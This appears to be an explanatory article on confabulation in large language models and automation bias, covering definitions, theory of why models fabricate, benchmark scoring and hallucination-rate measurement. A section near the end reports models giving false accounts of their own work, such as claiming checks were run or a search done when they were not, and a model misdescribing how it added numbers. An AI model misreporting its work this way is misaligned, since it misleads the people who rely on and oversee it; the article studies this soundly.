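# Confabulation in large language models and how automation bias lets it pass unchecked

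## What confabulation and automation bias mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Confabulation is fabricated but plausible output that a model states as fact without a sound basis. For example, a model may cite a court decision with a believable name and docket number that no court ever issued, or a quotation that its supposed author never wrote. These falsehoods read like the accurate sentences around them. The more common word is "hallucination", which usually covers a wider range of errors.

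Automation bias is people's tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output and to discount contrary information or not look for any. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits long before ChatGPT appeared. Confabulation and automation bias combine in an undetected error, which is a false statement that a model produced and at least one person let through before the work was used, filed or published.

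### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. Suppose someone asks for the target of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, and the reply has reached "KRAS G12". To use invented numbers, the model might give the correct token, "C", a probability of 0.6 and the wrong token, "D", a probability of 0.3. The finished sentence is equally fluent with either token, and it doesn't show the reader these probabilities.

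The picking step is called sampling. In the simplest setting, greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. More often it draws a token at random, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less probable ones. The draws depend on a random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same question may get a different answer if the seed changes.

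The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting each next token. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant by adjusting the parameters again, using sample dialogues and human judgements of which answers are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

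A large language model generates text by predicting likely tokens, and it doesn't look facts up unless the developer attaches a search tool. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore describes confabulation as a natural result of this design. The same process can produce either accurate or false text.

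### A word from the clinic

Neurologists and psychiatrists used the word "confabulation" first. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research, traces it to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. By 1901 Bonhoeffer had identified a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient appears to make up a memory to cover a gap.

*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes a patient with frontal brain damage, called Henry. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which they are not. Henry is sincere throughout. He has no reliable memory to draw on, and he offers what seems plausible given the rest of what he knows.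 His second answer, invented to support the first, resembles the confabulated reasoning and citations that NIST warns about in model output, which purport to justify a wrong answer.

Clinicians also report that confabulations are hard to spot. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, define them as statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with the patient's history, background, and present and future situation. Less than 5% of the confabulations in the studies they draw on were bizarre or fantastic. The rest were plausible, and an observer who did not know the patient's life could not tell them from true memories. One patient, MG, told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems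 too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. A woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, recalled that her illness began with a sore throat that kept her home from school, a story that was implausible only because she was 67.

An invented court decision may have no flaw in its wording. The way to expose it is verification, which means comparing the claim with a source independent of the model that produced it.

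The main argument for "confabulation" over rival terms is that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) make this argument in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. A language model makes things up, which is closer to what Henry does. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text models but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, object to "hallucination" because it stigmatises people who have hallucinations, and they prefer "AI misinformation". About 40% of respondents in one survey of researchers supported "fabrication", though NIST records the complaint that both it and "hallucination"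 attribute human characteristics to software.

The same complaint applies to "confabulation". *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, a paper critical of all such metaphors, argues that the word still presumes an agent with some stance towards the truth, which a program that generates sequences of signs does not have. Smith and colleagues concede the risk, and de Boer and colleagues limit the likeness to observable behaviour. Both patient and model fill gaps with something coherent, but the model has no episodic memory (memory of events it lived through) that could fail. The objection seems right about the word. It applies much less to the technical definitions, which describe patterns in output and would identify the same answers under any other name. The problem with these definitions is that they disagree with one another.

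### Three definitions and one drug

NIST's Generative AI Profile gives the broadest definition of confabulation: "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. It also includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts what the model generated earlier in the same context. The definition doesn't depend on what caused the output or whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. Applying it to a factual claim therefore takes only one answer and a reliable source to check it against.

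*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the drug Sotorasib, with identical instructions, sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. (KRAS is a protein that drives many cancers, and the last letter distinguishes one mutant form from another.) The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, false answers it gives in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Applying this definition requires sampling several answers to the same question, and semantic entropy measures how much their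 meaning varies.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for something close to the opposite pattern. They start from a question with a known answer and put it to the model in its original wording. Then they put it again under a set of test conditions: 30 paraphrases that add no hints, several instructions on how to answer, and five decoding settings. They call this a re-elicitation test, since its purpose is to see whether anything elicits the right answer without new information or further training. The labels follow from the results:

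- If the original wording draws the right answer, there is no hallucination to record.
- If it does not, but some other condition draws the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion.
- If no condition draws the right answer, and at least one draws an expression of uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty, which does not count as a hallucination.
- If every condition draws a wrong answer with no expressed uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

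A question Q is a confabulation exactly when, for every v in {c₀} ∪ V(Q), r(v) is neither correct nor uncertain, where c₀ is the original prompt, V(Q) is the set of other conditions, and r(v) is the response under condition v. The reasoning is that a model that answers correctly under some wording must have the knowledge in a usable form, while one that never does probably lacks it or cannot reach it, though a thirty-first paraphrase might have worked. Adding conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach. They find that about ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels.

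Kim and colleagues give rules explicit enough to apply to sotorasib, a drug they do not discuss. The table shows four ways a model might respond to the question about the drug's target.

| Answers across repeated and reworded questions | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes G12C (right), sometimes G12D (wrong) | Each confident G12D answer is a confabulation | Confabulation | Semantic illusion if the original prompt drew G12D; no error if it drew G12C |
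| G12D every time | Confabulation | Not a confabulation, because the error is consistent | Confabulation |
| A different wrong target each time | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| "Possibly G12D, but I am not sure", every time | Not a confabulation | Not a confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

The top two rows are the most worrying because the two definitions conflict there. A model that sometimes gives the right target confabulates under Farquhar and colleagues' definition but not under Kim and colleagues'. The reverse is true of a model that is wrong every time. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford co-wrote both papers, but the later one does not cite the earlier.

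The two definitions overlap in the third row. Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked one model what the STARD10 protein does (it carries lipids). The model said that it regulates a growth pathway, then that it has something to do with the cell's internal skeleton, then that it regulates genetic recombination. If no rewording had ever produced the right function, and the model had never hedged, this would count as a confabulation under both papers' definitions. Both papers also connect confabulation with missing knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues identify it by answers that vary, while the other paper identifies it by errors that persist.

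The right answers in the top row are also hard to classify. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on human memory, argues that falsity should not be part of the definition, because the same confabulatory process can produce a true memory. A model that gives G12C on six runs out of ten arguably has no sounder basis for its answer on those six than on the other four. Yet all the technical definitions count only false output, and a reader who gets a right answer by luck can't tell from the answer that it was luck.

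Because studies define confabulation differently, their "confabulation rates" may have almost nothing in common. Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other short factual questions. They classed 36% of the questions the models failed as confabulations and 62% as semantic illusions. Many of those semantic illusions could count as confabulations under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, which others also follow. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* contrasts confabulation with consistent error, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* looks for answers that conflict across repeated samples. A detector that relies on such conflicts can do well on confabulations under one definition and miss those under another.

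Small changes in procedure also change the figures substantially. When Kim and colleagues added the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to the test conditions, the confabulation share dropped from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Each question gets one label for its whole set of answers, so a single "I don't know" is enough to change the label. A user who typed the original wording may still have received a false answer stated as fact.

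Researchers can label even the same example differently. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, though they know it was Noah. De Boer and colleagues use the question as an example of a language model confabulating. Kim and colleagues treat it as the standard example of a semantic illusion and the source of the illusion's name.

Researchers also use the looser term, "hallucination", inconsistently. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. They found that 35% defined it as a confident error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty. Four said their own work had done so.

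### Lies, misconceptions and guesses

A lie involves an intention to deceive, which the clinical concept of confabulation excludes. Farquhar and colleagues likewise separate confabulation from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Developers need to know which problem they have because the remedies differ. A lawyer can check a citation the same way without knowing, since the false sentence may be identical in either case.

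Repeating a common misconception is a different fault. If the training text often claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model may repeat the claim. de Boer and colleagues would call such a model misinformed rather than confabulating, but NIST's definition includes the misconception if the model states it confidently. The re-elicitation test cannot distinguish a misconception from a gap in knowledge, because the model answers every paraphrase of the question wrongly in both cases. A misconception can also be harder for a person to catch than an invented fact. Many websites repeat the Great Wall claim, so a careless search seems to confirm it, whereas a search for an invented court decision should find no such case.

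A guess that the output marks as a guess is not a confabulation, and neither is abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Kim and colleagues draw the line here because of how confident errors affect the reader. Current models are fluent by default, so plausible wording does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it.

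### Automation bias and its relatives

NIST defines automation bias as excessive deference to automated systems. A cashier shows it when she insists on the till's total even after the customer points out that two loaves of bread cannot cost 90 dollars. She gives too little weight to information that contradicts the till.

Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely because one expects it to work. For example, a cook whose oven timer has never failed stops checking the food, so when the timer sticks, he doesn't notice until he sees smoke.

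Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satellite navigation onto a road that a sign marks as closed. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" where "from" should be because the spell-checker underlined nothing. With a language model, putting an invented reference into a report is a commission error. A doctor who misses a patient's allergy because the model's summary of the record left it out makes an omission error. Confabulation leads most directly to commission errors, because it gives people a false statement to act on.

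An aid is useless if its user always overrules it, so the remedy cannot be to distrust everything. Calibrated reliance means following an aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, with as much checking as its actual error rate and the stakes warrant. A traveller might trust a phone map to find a café but check the official road report before driving over a mountain pass in January. This is hard to do with a language model because a wrong answer can look almost identical to the right one, as in the Sotorasib example, where the two differ by a single letter and the reader sees only one of them.

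NIST's profile lists confabulation as one of twelve risks and places automation bias under another, "Human-AI Configuration", along with emotional entanglement and algorithmic aversion (the opposite fault of avoiding a useful system). NIST states that automation bias can exacerbate the risks of confabulation, but it does not quantify the effect and acknowledges that the downstream scale of confabulation is difficult to estimate.

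NIST also attributes over-reliance partly to the technology becoming more reliable. If people check a model's output less as the model improves, the number of confabulations that go unnoticed may fall by less than the total number, or in principle not fall at all. The size of this effect depends on how often the model is wrong and how often its readers check.

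## How a model comes to fabricate an answer, and how often

A language model repeats some falsehoods from its training text, but it would make things up even if every sentence in that text were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this for pretraining, under some assumptions, and argue that the usual way of grading models rewards making things up after pretraining. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, which is close to what NIST calls confabulation. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

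In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", in day-month format. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

The proof compares two tasks. One is generating statements. The other, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is sorting statements into true and false. Half the statements in the sorting test come from the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, the rule is to label a statement true when its probability is above 1/|E| and false otherwise. The theorem is then:

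err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, m is the share of the sorting test that it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. If falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are small. The model then generates falsehoods at least about twice as often as it missorts statements, so in this sense generating only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

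The factor of two comes from looking at each kind of sorting mistake:

- **A falsehood labelled true.** Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test. If the model labels it true, the model also generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **A truth labelled false.** Suppose the true statements below the threshold make up a share b of the training text, and so b/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold a total probability of about b. The truths there can take up at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Falsehoods get the rest.

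Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, and "I don't know" is not an option. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date false. It labels all the false dates correctly and the one true date incorrectly, which makes m equal to 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model generates a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

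The proof's most important assumption is calibration, and it assumes nothing about neural networks or next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect calibration after pretraining, which minimises cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the training text. If δ were not close to zero, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probability of everything above the threshold up or down, and a well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated. Models often lose some of this calibration in post-training.

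The theorem applies only to well-calibrated models of language. Kalai and colleagues disagree with writers who have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it is a badly calibrated model of language. A finished assistant could fall outside the theorem for the same reason, so the theorem explains why post-training is needed to reduce hallucination but doesn't show that it must fail.

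### Facts that the training text gives only once

Sorting true statements from false ones is easy when the truth follows a pattern. Models rarely misspell "greetings", because the same spelling rules recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model work out another person's.

For arbitrary facts like these, the 2025 paper gives a second bound, which extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. The bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that occur exactly once in training divided by the number of training examples. Roughly, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

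Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though the model could have memorised them, because they indicate how many facts do not appear at all. This idea comes from Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she has seen only once, should expect roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species new to her. Similarly, a high singleton rate in the training text means that many of the questions people ask will be about facts missing from it.

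The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays |E| is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term shrinks as the training set grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million. The familiar "at least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. It is a good approximation because Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate.

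In this stylised setting, each fact has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, there is only one way to write it, and users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that follow-up experiments largely support the link between the singleton rate and hallucination. This link also fits the common experience that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats those facts many times.

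Missing facts are only one source of error. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. The question itself contained all the information needed, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Unusual questions also cause errors, as do falsehoods in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their bounds because their proof leaves out such falsehoods.

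### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training reduces these errors, and RLHF has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues explain why confident guesses survive post-training by comparing models to students taking an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

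Comparing models on accuracy alone can mislead. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was two percentage points more accurate, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

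The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

A model with confidence p should answer when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by (1 − t) and cancelling the pt terms reduces this condition to p > t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake, and the *Nature* version has 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, t is 0, so the model should answer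 in both cases.

With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer (t = 0.5), GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 out of 100 on SimpleQA and o4-mini would score −51. The newer model now does much better, but a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0.

It is unclear how much fabrication benchmark scoring explains. Kalai and colleagues call their mathematics trivial, and it shows only what a score-maximising test-taker would do. Developers choose their own training signals, so a company that wants fewer fabrications can penalise them privately whatever the public benchmarks reward. The reply in the *Nature* paper is that benchmark scores influence every stage of development, from the choice of data to the choice of which model to release, so a method that reduces fabrication but lowers accuracy by two points has trouble getting adopted. That seems plausible,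 but neither paper tests it directly by training otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and comparing them. Vempala called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

The 2026 version adds an experiment on the narrower question of which scoring rule would lead a developer to adopt a known remedy. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under the remedy, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

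They then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. For convenience, they gave the model t points for abstaining and deducted nothing for errors, which creates the same incentive. (At t = 0.75, a model that is 60% confident earns 0.6 points on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining.) The remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining earns nothing, they instead used the second answer to let the model pick the better of the two.

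Stating the penalty also helped without the remedy. With a penalty of 1 point per error, mentioning it in the question raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models therefore guess partly because the question seems to call for it, and one sentence of instruction can change that. But although all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, they did not abstain nearly enough, and they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

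Users rarely state a scoring rule when they ask a question, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without one are closer to real use. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedges such as "I would guess". Even when a model can use a search engine, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess if the search finds nothing useful.

### Inside the model

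The statistical argument treats the model as a black box. Researchers have also looked inside the model for what determines whether it answers or declines. They mainly use a method that splits the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular city or a line of computer code.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from March 2025, describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether it answers a question or declines. A group of features that favour declining is active by default. When a question names someone or something familiar, other features activate and suppress that group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because his familiar name leads to this suppression. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replies that it can't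 find a record of him.

The fault arises when the model recognizes a name but cannot recall the answer. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his, so it produced a likely title for someone in his field.

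Ferrando and colleagues, in a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference, found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models and tested whether they cause the behaviour. Turning up the "known entity" feature made a model invent attributes for entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss, while turning up the opposite feature made it refuse questions about entities it knew. Because the researchers changed one internal quantity and saw the behaviour change, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But both studies used fairly small models from 2024. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines the same choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

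If the mechanism is general, users have most reason to be careful when they ask about a moderately well-known researcher, judge or drug. A model would recognise the name but have retained few of the details, so it would be less likely to decline the question than if the subject were completely unknown.

### Why one invention leads to another, and why references are easy to invent

Because each token depends on all the tokens before it, the probability of a whole text is a product of conditional probabilities:

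p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In this formula, words that the model invented a moment earlier count the same as words that the user supplied. Suppose a model has just written that a man got his doctorate at Harvard, when he actually got it at Carnegie Mellon. If the user then asks who supervised him, Harvard professors become more likely answers because they fit the text so far. Kalai and colleagues list this "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination that earlier research identified. It makes a fabricated passage more coherent as it gets longer, much as Henry's adopted children made his account of a four-month marriage more coherent.

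Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (2002), DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles are plausible but wrong.

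Models are prone to fabricating references. Training text contains an enormous number of them, so a model learns very well what a machine learning dissertation title sounds like, or how a journal, volume and page range fit together. But it can't work out from these patterns which title belongs to which person, because that is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday.

But as Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* paper, the singleton argument does not explain invented references very well. Academics publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on its author's web page and CV, on the journal's site and in other people's bibliographies. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training text, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that the network stores titles badly. A database built from the same text would return each title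 exactly, while a neural network spreads the information over parameters that it also uses for everything else. If so, adding more training text would not be enough to prevent invented references.

Models should get quotations wrong even more often than birthdays, though there is less evidence for this. A quotation usually has only one right wording and a practically unlimited number of wrong ones, compared with 364 wrong answers for a birthday. A model that has retained the gist of a speech and the speaker's manner can produce a sentence that fits both but that the speaker never said. That sentence would be correct as a paraphrase, but it is a fabrication when presented as a quotation.

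### False accounts of the model's own work

A model can also fabricate statements about itself. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model falsely described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to do addition in some other way during training. Asking a model how it reached an answer therefore doesn't verify the answer, because the explanation is also generated text.

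Reports of completed work matter more in practice, because people now give models long tasks and read only the final message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, describes two tests of such reports. One counts how often the final message of a coding task misrepresents what happened, for instance by claiming that the model took an action or ran a check when it did not, had a tool it lacked, or was still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this four times as often as Astra.

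In the other test, the model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message does not mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Users can easily miss this failure, and they will trust an answer from memory more if they believe the model searched the web for it.

The fourfold improvement from Sol to Astra doesn't show how common the problem is in either model. The rates could be 40% and 10%, or 0.4% and 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke misreporting and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it in the company's own products. These choices should make the measured rates higher than those in ordinary use.

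OpenAI classes these failures as deception, partly because it sees them as a possible sign that a model prioritizes finishing the task over other considerations. A false "all tests passed" could equally be a confabulation, since reports on coding work usually end that way. A reader can't tell which it was from the final message, but can check the claim against the log of what the software ran.

### What the published rates measure

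Published "hallucination rates" for good models range from below 1% to well above 50%. Much of the spread comes from testers dividing the number of errors by different totals.

Suppose a model writes 100 reports with 50 factual claims each, and checkers find 40 false claims, spread over 35 of the reports. Then 0.8% of the claims are false (40 out of 5,000), and 35% of the reports contain at least one false claim. The per-claim rate is more useful to someone who wants a single fact from a report, and the per-report rate is more useful to someone who has to sign a whole report.

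OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, show a milder version of the same gap. According to AIgazine, 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, were 1.5% and 8.8%. The prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations. A separate grading model checked the answers with web access, which the tested model may not have had.

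Longer replies widen the gap between the share of claims that are false and the share of replies that contain a false claim. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being false, a reply with ten claims would have a 7.7% chance of containing at least one false claim. Snowballing, in which one false claim leads to others, narrows this gap because it concentrates errors in fewer replies.

When a test allows abstention, the error rate also depends on whether the denominator includes the questions a model declined to answer. The table below gives the results for the four models in the *Nature* experiment, with no penalty mentioned in the question and no remedy applied. The percentages for wrong answers and abstentions are derived from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published, so they are approximate.

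| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The third column shows how often a user who asks these questions will receive a false answer, and the last shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest share in the third column and the highest in the last, because it had the most right answers by a wide margin but almost always answered wrongly when it did not have the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had far fewer right answers and abstained on about half of the rest. Kalai and colleagues ran the models on default settings and caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

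The last column can also mislead when a model is very good. A model might answer 975 of 1,000 questions correctly, get 9 wrong and abstain on 16. The 9 it got wrong are 0.9% of all the questions, but 36% of the 25 it did not answer correctly.

The best-known benchmark that uses this denominator is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, without web search. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

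On this edition, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. The most accurate model therefore gave more than four times as many wrong answers as the model with the best net score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and an accuracy of at most 66% at that setting, so it answered at most about 18% of the questions wrongly.

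Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It almost never gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, even though accuracy remains a headline measure on most benchmarks. A developer can evidently resist the pressure to guess that such grading creates. Judging by the figures for Fable 5.1, some developers may have resisted it less, or may be willing to accept more wrong answers in exchange for more right ones.

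These scores are not comparable with those from the benchmark's first version, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models now score lower even though they have not got worse. The remaining questions are hard by design, so a person who asks a model about well-known facts should see far fewer errors than these figures suggest.

Results were similar in a multilingual test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of its system card, reports that the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly, marked 55.2% as "Unsure" and so answered about a third correctly. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about 18%. The digest also reports that when a question rested on a false assumption, such as a request for details of an event that never took place, Mythos Preview rejected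 the assumption 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In about one case in five, a user who starts from a mistaken belief may therefore get an answer that builds on it.

The fabrication rate depends on the task as much as on the denominator. In a summarisation test, the model is given the source text and errs by adding something the text does not contain. *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, a 2025 comparison by The Day After AI, reports a lowest rate of about 0.6% on one such test, from the company Vectara, and a rate of around 33% for OpenAI's o3 on PersonQA, which asks for facts about people. The models differed as well as the tests, but most of the gap probably reflects the difference between restating a text and recalling a fact. A low rate on summaries therefore doesn't show that a model can be trusted to give references from memory.

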